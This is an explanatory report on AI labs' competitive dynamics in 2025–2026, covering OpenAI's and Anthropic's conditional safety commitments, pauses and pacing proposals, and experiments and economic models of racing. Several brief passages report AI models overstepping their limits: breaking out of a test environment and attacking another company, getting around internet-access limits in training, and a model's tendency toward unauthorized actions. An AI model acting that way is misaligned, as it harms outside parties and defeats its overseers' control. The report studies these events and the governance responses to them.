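In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It planned to settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

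OpenAI didn't specify who would decide whether a rival qualified, or on what evidence. Its promise requires the rival to be close to AGI, ahead of OpenAI and well-intentioned, and people can disagree about all three. If Altman's August 2026 prediction of an internal AGI by the end of the year was right, any rival level with OpenAI presumably had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. But the promise covers only a project that gets close before OpenAI does, so Altman had no reason to apply it as long as he believed OpenAI was ahead.

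OpenAI might stand down for a rival that had exaggerated its progress, or keep racing because it underrated one. The second mistake is more likely, because OpenAI would make it by carrying on as usual. The first is also less likely because a bluffing rival would have to negotiate an agreement, and OpenAI could ask to see the model first. The Charter also gives OpenAI a reason to keep racing, since OpenAI wrote in it that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence.

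*Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited OpenAI's promise to step aside as part of a structure that gave the company good incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, 2026, set out a new list that omitted the promise. Altman expected that OpenAI would at times have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

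That is a natural reading, but Altman didn't say he was withdrawing the promise, even though he committed in the same post to being transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the promise may still have stood formally in December 2026, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

Altman may have changed his mind about the remedy. Earlier that April he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" to it and that the only solution is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this would not want to help one project finish first, however careful it was.

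### Permission to loosen safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for models that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

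OpenAI added a rule about rivals in April 2025. If one of them "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company attached four conditions. It would:

- confirm rigorously that the risk had actually changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
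- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of internal safety leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The people who would decide whether a rival had been careless therefore also run a company that competes with that rival.

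The rule has a sensible argument behind it. If anyone can already get a dangerous ability from a rival's model, withholding it protects the public less. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that comparing risks can be meaningful even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. The nuclear and transport industries also look at the risk that one more activity adds, but the brief calls it unusual to measure that risk against one's competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out the rule, and asked for comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats from advanced AI.

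Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 10% chance of severe harm. Five other developers then loosen their safeguards, and each adds about one percentage point. Each can truthfully claim to have added little, but together they have raised the risk to around 15%. The fourth condition still lets the least careful developer determine how far the others may go, but it rules out the worst kind of spiral, because two companies that must each stay stricter than the other can't keep loosening their safeguards in response to each other.

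A mistaken belief could trigger this rule, though less easily than the 2018 promise, because OpenAI can test a rival's released model. Judging the safeguards around that model is harder. Even the British government's testers could not properly check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. In its November 30, 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI admitted to making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Without that knowledge, it can hardly confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are worse.

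In May, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest OpenAI has published. The company doesn't seem to have used the rule about rivals, since doing so would have required a public announcement.

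### Anthropic's conditional restraint

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if it did not have the protections that the policy required for each capability level. This commitment did not mention rivals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund contrast this system with the one that replaced it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The larger change was to separate what Anthropic would do regardless of what others did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

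There are some large gaps between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise governments. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even such a team could not get catastrophic help by misusing or stealing the model. Meeting that standard would probably require much tighter security against theft.

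Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but changed its rules because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

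Anthropic also adopted commitments that depend on competitors. It aims to stay in line with the industry recommendations where it "can be confident" that other relevant developers are doing the same. The news site Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its safety policy therefore depends partly on its estimate of its own lead, which is awkward when a lead on Epoch's index can be smaller than the margin of error.

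Anthropic itself decides whether it is confident, and it has acknowledged that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to judge every developer's safety arguments. Until they do, it will rely on what rivals publish and on its own impression of them.

Critics objected that the old policy had read as an unconditional promise. Defenders of the change replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if others did not follow similar rules. Both are right about the text, but revising a public promise embarrasses a company more than applying a condition that the promise already included.

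The three rules treat uncertainty about a rival very differently:

| | OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival does | Nears AGI first, with good values | Releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Follows strict industry-wide standards |
| What the company then does | Stops competing and helps | May loosen its safeguards | Follows those standards too |
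| Who decides | Not specified | OpenAI's leadership, with advice and oversight | Anthropic |
| What happens if it is unsure | It keeps competing | It keeps its safeguards | It may stop short of those standards |

Developers usually can't tell what their rivals are doing. Of the three rules, only the Preparedness Framework favors caution in that case. Under the other two, a company keeps racing or falls back on the weaker of two plans.

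Anthropic published four versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on July 8. It keeps the division between the two lists and the appendix of commitments related to competitors, both of which Anthropic introduced in version 3.0.

### Evidence that competition shortened safety work

The Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models for dangers, down from months. The sources said testers had six months with GPT-4, while some had less than a week with o3, because the company was under pressure to keep its competitive edge. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

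The Decoder connected these reports with the new Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published days later. It described automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. OpenAI had six months to test GPT-4, when it had no close rival. A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, but automated tests mostly find problems that somebody has thought to look for. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. If that is right, a test lasting under a week could easily miss something comparable.

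Developers also published safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and risks, and published a brief one weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI launched Deep Research on February 2 of that year and published its safety document on February 25. In April it launched GPT-4.1 without one, saying that this was not a frontier model. A day later, OpenAI promised to "continue to publish" its findings with each frontier release and gave Deep Research as an example. Late or missing documents don't prove that a company tested less, but they do show that neither company delayed these launches to let outsiders read about the risks first.

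In November 2026, The Indian Express carried a Reuters report on OpenAI's security. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had complained about lax controls since before ChatGPT, and that some came to think managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many unrelated projects. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, the closed environments where it tests new models. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that with such intense competition, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

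Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokeswoman, replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the program "doing its job". OpenAI also said that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted systems and now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one source, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, which suggests that its managers thought there was a lot to fix.

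The staff are still inferring their managers' motives. AI companies also keep their research open internally because it attracts good researchers and helps them come up with ideas. But the companies compete for researchers too, so this explanation still involves some rivalry.

### How slowing down became respectable

As early as May 2023, OpenAI proposed in *Governance of superintelligence* that the leading developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with an international body to back the agreement. The proposal had little visible effect on anyone's plans for the next three years.

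At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would need coordination. Amodei agreed that he would prefer more time, though neither man's remarks committed his company to slowing down. Amodei said the obstacle was that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology, and he was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if they were the only two competing.

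In July, employees of several large developers signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. One of them was Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. By publicly criticizing the pace of their own employers, the signatories took a greater risk than their bosses had at Davos.

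That month OpenAI also discovered that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. On August 18 it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter rules had caused significant costs and delays. The new monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) describes a shift of resources toward safety.

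As a costly signal, the pause was much better evidence than a speech, because OpenAI gave up training time it could not recover without asking a rival to do the same. But OpenAI had just had a very public accident, and it might have paused to protect its reputation or to satisfy officials. The hold on the largest run ended on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

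Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take without its rivals' cooperation.

Altman matched that commitment and explained his position two days later. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, he wrote that "we do not mean 'stopping'" and that progress would continue to be rapid, but that developers should accept moving more slowly than they could. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he also said companies could begin without waiting for new laws or an antitrust exemption. The exemption matters because competitors who agree to limit what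 they produce may be breaking competition law. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who had once hoped to provoke Google into competing, welcomed "deliberate pacing".

On September 20, an OpenAI model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The company has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

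On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its tendency to take unauthorized actions, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The delay was probably not a publicity move, although OpenAI confirmed it one day before AI executives met President Trump. Companies do not usually hold back a flagship release for one day of good publicity, and the Wall Street Journal had broken the story.

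The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI admitted that its safety cases could not yet be as rigorous as those used in aviation and nuclear power.

The promised evaluators began to arrive in the autumn. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", but told employees not to share information about its models' design because of the high risk of leaks. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

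OpenAI also fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, after investigating leaks about its model designs. The company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising concerns. The researchers disputed this. Balesni had been arguing that companies should agree not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Such an agreement needs outsiders to check the designs, which are what each company most wants to hide from its rivals.

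On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described its approach as "pacing the development and release of our models". It gave the pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra as examples and acknowledged that the new requirements slow releases. Twelve days later, in Altman's essay with Greg Brockman, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and a requirement to prove that safeguards are adequate at each new threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman warning that "the details will matter a lot".

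OpenAI favors measuring the thresholds with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text, and each laboratory calculates it on its own data, so laboratories would need a common test before they could set a shared limit.

### Who gains when a leader slows down

Some people suspect that slowing AI development protects the companies already in front. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* links to an article headlined "AI safety or market control?", about accusations that the big developers were slowing AI progress. The worry is strongest for shared rules, because safety cases and outside auditors cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a limit on capability would stop anyone from overtaking the leaders.

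The details of the proposals somewhat weaken the suspicion that developers seek regulation to protect their own position. OpenAI's 2023 plan exempted models below a high threshold, and Anthropic wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. The pauses don't fit the suspicion very well either, because they disadvantaged only OpenAI, while its rivals were free to keep training. A company that wanted to protect its position would lobby for rules that bind everyone and keep training at full speed in the meantime.

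Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that slowing down would hand the lead to China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* raised the same problem between two US companies.

OpenAI's announced pauses lasted two weeks in August and 11 days in September, or 25 days in total. If each day of pausing delayed its next model by a day, OpenAI lost about one point on Epoch's index, a difference too small to measure on the index. The delay would equal 12% of an American lead over China of about seven months, but half of the 1.6-month gap between first and second place in September. The true delay could have been longer, since many research projects stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to safer systems, or shorter, since some work continued throughout.

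The objection is therefore much stronger between American companies than between the United States and China, at least for pauses as short as these; a six-month pause would be different. OpenAI wrote in September that it would push for international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop", which would help with both kinds of rival if adopted. In the meantime, each developer has to guess whether the others would pause too, a problem economists were modeling that summer.

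### Promises and launches

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released 12 models between October 7 and November 18, about one every three and a half days. Amar Ujala counted 44 releases for the year through November 18, which leaves 32 between January 1 and October 6, or about one every nine days. The companies released models more than twice as often after their leaders endorsed pacing as before.

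The autumn's launches look bad, but launches are a poor measure of pacing because developers had already been splitting their progress into smaller releases. Meta had also committed less to pacing than OpenAI or Anthropic had. Most of the models were probably well into training before Amodei published his essay.

Capability growth is a better test, and it didn't slow either. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 167 in early September to about 174 in late November, roughly twice the usual rate, although the margins of error are wide. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, but it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so customers waited less than two months.

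None of the companies had said how much slower it would go, or compared with what. OpenAI can claim, probably correctly, that its models would have improved even faster without the pauses. But nobody could have shown that it broke its commitment in November, because any speed below the maximum meets Altman's definition of pacing.

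## Experiments and models on falling behind and slowing down, July to September 2026

Between July and September 2026, researchers studied how competitors decide whether to slow down. Some researchers paid people to play a simple AI race game against each other, then had language models play the same game. Two economists worked out when firms that care only about profit would slow down.

### A race for two players

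*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes a game played by people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Each player ran a company that competed with one anonymous rival for "technological supremacy".

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, whatever the rival did:

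| Player's choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

The winner could then lose every point from the race:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe.

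The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players ran the same risk, but a loser ran none.

Suppose that Anna and Ben play with a maximum risk of 60%:

| Round | Anna | Ben | Anna's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 step, 1 point | 1 step, 1 point |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.5 steps, 3.4 points | 2 steps, 1.6 points |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4 steps, 5.4 points | 3.5 steps, 3.6 points |
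| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 5 steps, 6 points | 5 steps, 6 points |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 6 steps, 6.6 points | 6.5 steps, 8.4 points |

If the race ends there, Ben wins by half a step and has 108.4 points. He chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so he has a 36% chance of losing all his points, which leaves him with 69.4 on average. Anna keeps her 6.6 points. If Ben had chosen Safe in the last round, the two would have tied, and he would have ended up with about 43 points on average.

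The prize matters far more than the points from each round. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds wins 100 points instead of 50. That choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Frequent risk-taking would therefore be unsurprising.

### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%.

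The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum risk after the first results had differed from their predictions. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups in an unadjusted comparison. But South Africans made up 69% of this group, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum risk and 43% of the group with a 90% maximum risk. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

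They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. In their fullest analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round (log-odds coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after seeing the rival do so.

This is the paper's strongest result, but it is less secure than its small p-value suggests, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. They had preregistered a type of model that gives each pair of players its own baseline, which allows for some pairs playing Unsafe throughout. In that model, the coefficient is only 0.282, which multiplies the odds by 1.3, and p rises to 0.057.

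The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. In the fullest analysis, it depends on what both players did in the previous round:

| Previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.30 |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.17 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.21 |

A negative number means that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. The title describes this pattern, but it appears clearly only after both players chose Safe. Even then, p is 0.048 if the analysis includes the player's first choice of the game and 0.113 if it doesn't. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players seem to have chosen it again more often when they were ahead, although the paper gives no margins of error for the combined effects in the last three rows.

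A player's position in this game is hard to study because it results from earlier choices. A player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders include many people who simply like choosing Unsafe. This could hide a real fear of falling behind, and it means the data can't show that falling behind "drives" anything. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates are associations, not causes, but their title doesn't reflect this. A title about players tending to copy their rivals would have been more accurate.

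A player who is behind might also choose Unsafe for a simpler reason. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can take the extra points at no risk. This isn't true of real developers, since an accident can also ruin a company in third place.

The researchers also simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread. With a maximum risk of 10%, the most successful strategy was to choose Unsafe every time. At 60% it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The simulation reproduced the broad differences between the groups, but it fitted best when success had very little influence on which strategies spread. None of its strategies takes position into account, so the simulation provides no evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

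The experiment provides little evidence of how much competition harms safety, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. The players were also individuals with two minutes for each decision and £2 to win, while a laboratory has months to decide, advisers to consult and billions of dollars at stake. Laboratories could still copy their rivals, as the players did. OpenAI has formalized this response in a rule that lets it loosen safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without them.

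### Language models in the same race

In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, tested seven language models on the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They also ran races with three, four and five companies.

Before interpreting the models' choices, the researchers tested whether they understood the game by asking 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Models could be good at recalling the rules but bad at keeping track of the race or calculating a choice's average payoff. Giving them the correct arithmetic could change their later choices, and so could relabeling the two answers, even though the game stayed the same.

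Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond very differently to risk, to their rivals and to their own position. The models' play was also more extreme and less varied than people's.

Adding competitors had no consistent effect, which is odd given the payoffs. In the larger races, the companies share a fixed reward each round, and each company that chooses Safe pays 1 point for its precautions. If all N companies choose Safe, each one earns

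4 ÷ N − 1.

When every company is careful, each earns 1 point a round with two companies, nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five. A player guided by points should therefore feel more pressure as the number of companies grows. The models did not respond in a common way, which suggests that they were not simply following the payoffs, or that each understood them differently.

These results are a good reason not to use language models as cheap substitutes for people in simulations of AI races, at least without the kind of checks that Pham and colleagues made. If new labels can change whether a model chooses Unsafe, that choice is poor evidence of the model's attitude to safety and even poorer evidence of what a chief executive would do.

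### Firms that can stop only once

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked why coordination is so hard when the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both say they would rather slow down together. Fudenberg also co-wrote the 1983 work on patent races in which a tiny lead makes the follower quit.

In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster may end both firms' profits forever, but only while at least one firm continues. The risk depends on how advanced the leader is.

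The model measures danger by a hazard, the rate at which disasters happen. A hazard of 0.1 a year gives a 9.5% chance of disaster within a year. A firm whose rival has stopped will also stop as soon as the hazard is at least as high as the rate at which more progress would raise its profits.

This comparison limits how far the race can go if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Once two equally advanced firms reach the point where more progress is no longer worth the risk, either can stop without fear of falling behind, because the other will see it stop and have no reason to go on. In every equilibrium (a pair of plans where neither firm could do better by changing only its own), both firms have stopped by that point.

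There is also a floor. The leader always goes at least as far as it would if its rival had never made any progress.

One of the paper's examples shows how far apart the two limits can be. Better technology raises a firm's profits by 30% a year, and taking customers from the rival adds another 50% while the firms are level. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows by 40% a year. It reaches 0.8, the combined rate of profit growth, after

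ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 3.5 years.

A firm whose rival was stuck at the start would stop after only 1.9 years, because it would have fewer customers left to take. Competition can therefore push the technology almost twice as far, even when both firms are rational and have perfect information. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for AI.

### Slow news and low trust

A firm that stops first is in trouble if its rival takes a long time to notice. The rival pulls further ahead in the meantime, and the risk of disaster continues. Fudenberg and Koh study this in a simpler case, where

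yearly profit = exp(a × own technology − b × rival's technology).

Here a measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and b how much it loses from its rival's. The hazard, h, is constant, and r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. In the paper's example, a = 0.5, b = 0.25, h = 1 and r = 0.1. The possible outcomes are worth the following multiples of a firm's current yearly profit:

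| What happens | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1 ÷ r | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1 ÷ (r + h − a + b) | 1.18 |
| This firm stops and its rival never does | 1 ÷ (r + h + b) | 0.74 |

Both firms would much rather stop together than race. But if a firm thinks its rival will continue until it hears that the firm has stopped, stopping first pays only if the news travels fast enough. The average delay must be shorter than

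(h − a + b) ÷ (r × a),

which is 15 years in this example. With a longer delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although stopping together remains one too. The limit is so generous because a hazard of 1 a year means a 63% chance of disaster within the first year, and firms in that much danger will wait a long time for a reply.

Fast news has its own drawback, because each firm would prefer to stop second. If both firms are sure to be rational, this does little harm: they may go slightly past the ceiling, but by less as the delay shrinks.

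When firms don't trust each other, faster news of whether a rival has stopped can ruin an agreement to stop together. Two rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment even if each thinks the other may be of a type that never stops. But each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmation that the other stopped, and the faster that news arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting for it.

The example above shows how this happens. Let the odds that the rival is rational be 0.09, which is a probability of about 8%. If the rival never stops, a firm that waits for proof gains 1.18 − 0.74, or 0.44, compared with stopping immediately. If the rival is rational and stops, waiting costs the firm some of the benefit of stopping together. It will stop at the agreed moment only if

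0.09 × cost of waiting ≥ 0.44.

With an average delay of four years, the loss from waiting is 5.9 and the left side is 0.53, so the agreement holds. With a delay of one year, the loss falls to 3.1 and the left side to 0.28, so both firms wait for proof and never get it.

An even shorter delay helps again, because a firm can now afford to stop first and expect a rational rival to follow soon:

| Average delay | Stop at an agreed moment? | Stop first? | Result |
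|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Yes | No | Firms may stop at once or race forever |
| 1 year | No | No | Firms always race forever |
| 6 months | No | Yes | Racing forever is no longer certain |

The improvement in the last row is small, because the model guarantees only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most about 90%.

This warning about transparency applies only under narrow conditions. In the example, faster news can make endless racing certain only if firms believe the chance that their rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the formulas give a range of 34% to 42%. Above the range, faster news never has this effect. Just below it, firms race forever if news is slow, but fast enough news gives them a reason to be the first to stop. They race forever regardless of the speed of news only if the chance is below about 5%, or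 13% with the lower hazard.

The assumption that stopping is permanent is a bigger limitation, since OpenAI resumed training after both of its announced pauses in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling no longer holds if firms can restart.

They also consider what happens if technology remains dangerous after both firms stop. In that case, firms are restrained by how fast the danger is growing, not by how great it already is. A severe but constant danger can't stop the race, because a firm faces that danger whether or not it keeps racing. Firms in great danger also have less future profit to protect, which makes them more willing to add to the risk.

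### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

In September, twelve days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) released a second model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, that allows for both possibilities. In it, each firm can change its speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (racing).

In this model, safety research sets a threshold for how capable AI can be without any risk. The threshold rises at a speed g between zero and one. If the more capable firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, even while they pause. Profits follow the same formula as before, with a greater than b, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

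Suppose that both firms are exactly at the threshold. They can pace themselves by advancing at speed g, so that safety research keeps up. Each firm's profits then grow at a rate of g × (a − b). Discounting future profits at rate r gives

value of pacing = 1 ÷ (r − g(a − b)).

If both firms race instead, profits grow at the full rate of a − b. But every future profit arrives only if no disaster has happened by then, which has the same effect as adding h to the discount rate:

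value of racing = 1 ÷ (r + h − (a − b)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger than the other:

r − g(a − b) ≤ r + h − (a − b), or in other words h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The right side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. With g = 0.5, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, it is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 a year. Pacing is therefore worth at least as much to the pair as racing if the hazard is 0.1 a year or more. For example, if the hazard is 0.15 and r is 0.25, pacing is worth 6.7 times current yearly profit and racing is worth 5 times.

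The derivation assumes that the hazard is constant above the threshold. If the hazard increases with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. Patient firms are then more willing to pace, because they care more about the greater dangers later in the race.

Faster safety research also favors pacing, because firms that stay at the threshold give up less growth. If g were 0.9 in the example, a hazard of only 0.02 a year would be enough.

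### Why firms that prefer pacing may still race

Two firms can both prefer pacing and still end up racing, since neither can slow the other down by slowing itself. Fudenberg and Koh find two cut-offs:

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.1 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From (1 − g)(a − b) to (1 − g)a | 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

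The lower cut-off is the one derived above. If the hazard is below it, a firm does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so no promise to pace is believable.

The upper cut-off doesn't include b because it applies to a firm whose rival races no matter what. Slowing down doesn't hold such a rival back, so the firm loses (1 − g)a of its own profit growth. Its only gain is less risk, and it gets that only if it is the leader, because the leader's capability determines the hazard. Above the upper cut-off, the leader still benefits from slowing down until its rival catches up.

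Between the cut-offs, firms do what they expect each other to do. Statements like Amodei's and Altman's could therefore affect what firms do by changing those expectations, even if the statements aren't binding. But a firm that planned to race would also want its rival to expect pacing, so a wise rival would want some evidence.

In the equilibrium with pacing, the firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may hold back and wait for it. Once they are level at the threshold, both pace. A tie is safer here than in *Racing to the precipice* because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a single winner builds the AI, while in this model both firms can go on earning profits indefinitely.

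In the model, letting the follower catch up is safe only because a follower adds no risk while it races. If a less capable company can still cause a disaster through carelessness, encouraging it to hurry would be a bad idea.

Pacing can also come too late. If two level firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety research catches up, and they face the hazard while they wait. With a hazard of 0.15 and the other numbers as before, the formulas imply that the firms will wait only if catching up takes no more than about 15 months, because racing is worth more to them than a longer pause.

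Fudenberg and Koh show that when a is greater than r + h and the hazard lies between the cut-offs, both firms can earn more by taking turns to develop at a risky speed than by pacing. The numbers in the example meet this condition, so two firms that cooperated perfectly might still choose to risk disaster.

### How much secrecy pacing can survive

Everything so far assumes that firms can see each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay, L, between building a model and deploying it. Until it is deployed, the model is invisible to rivals and creates neither profit nor risk.

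A firm can now race in secret. When its rival finds out, the firm has a lead of (1 − g) × L, and the rival can't close it because both then race at full speed. With a constant hazard, the paper's formula for the value of this plan becomes

(1 − x) ÷ (r + h − a + gb) + x ÷ (r + h − a + b), where x = exp(−(r + h − a + gb) × L).

The first part is the profit while the rival still paces, and the second is the profit after the rival starts racing too. Firms can keep pacing as long as the total is no more than the value of pacing. With a = 0.5, b = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.25, this gives the following limits:

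| Hazard a year | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.105 | 2.7 months |
| 0.11 | 5.3 months |
| 0.15 | 28 months |
| 0.25 or more | Any delay |

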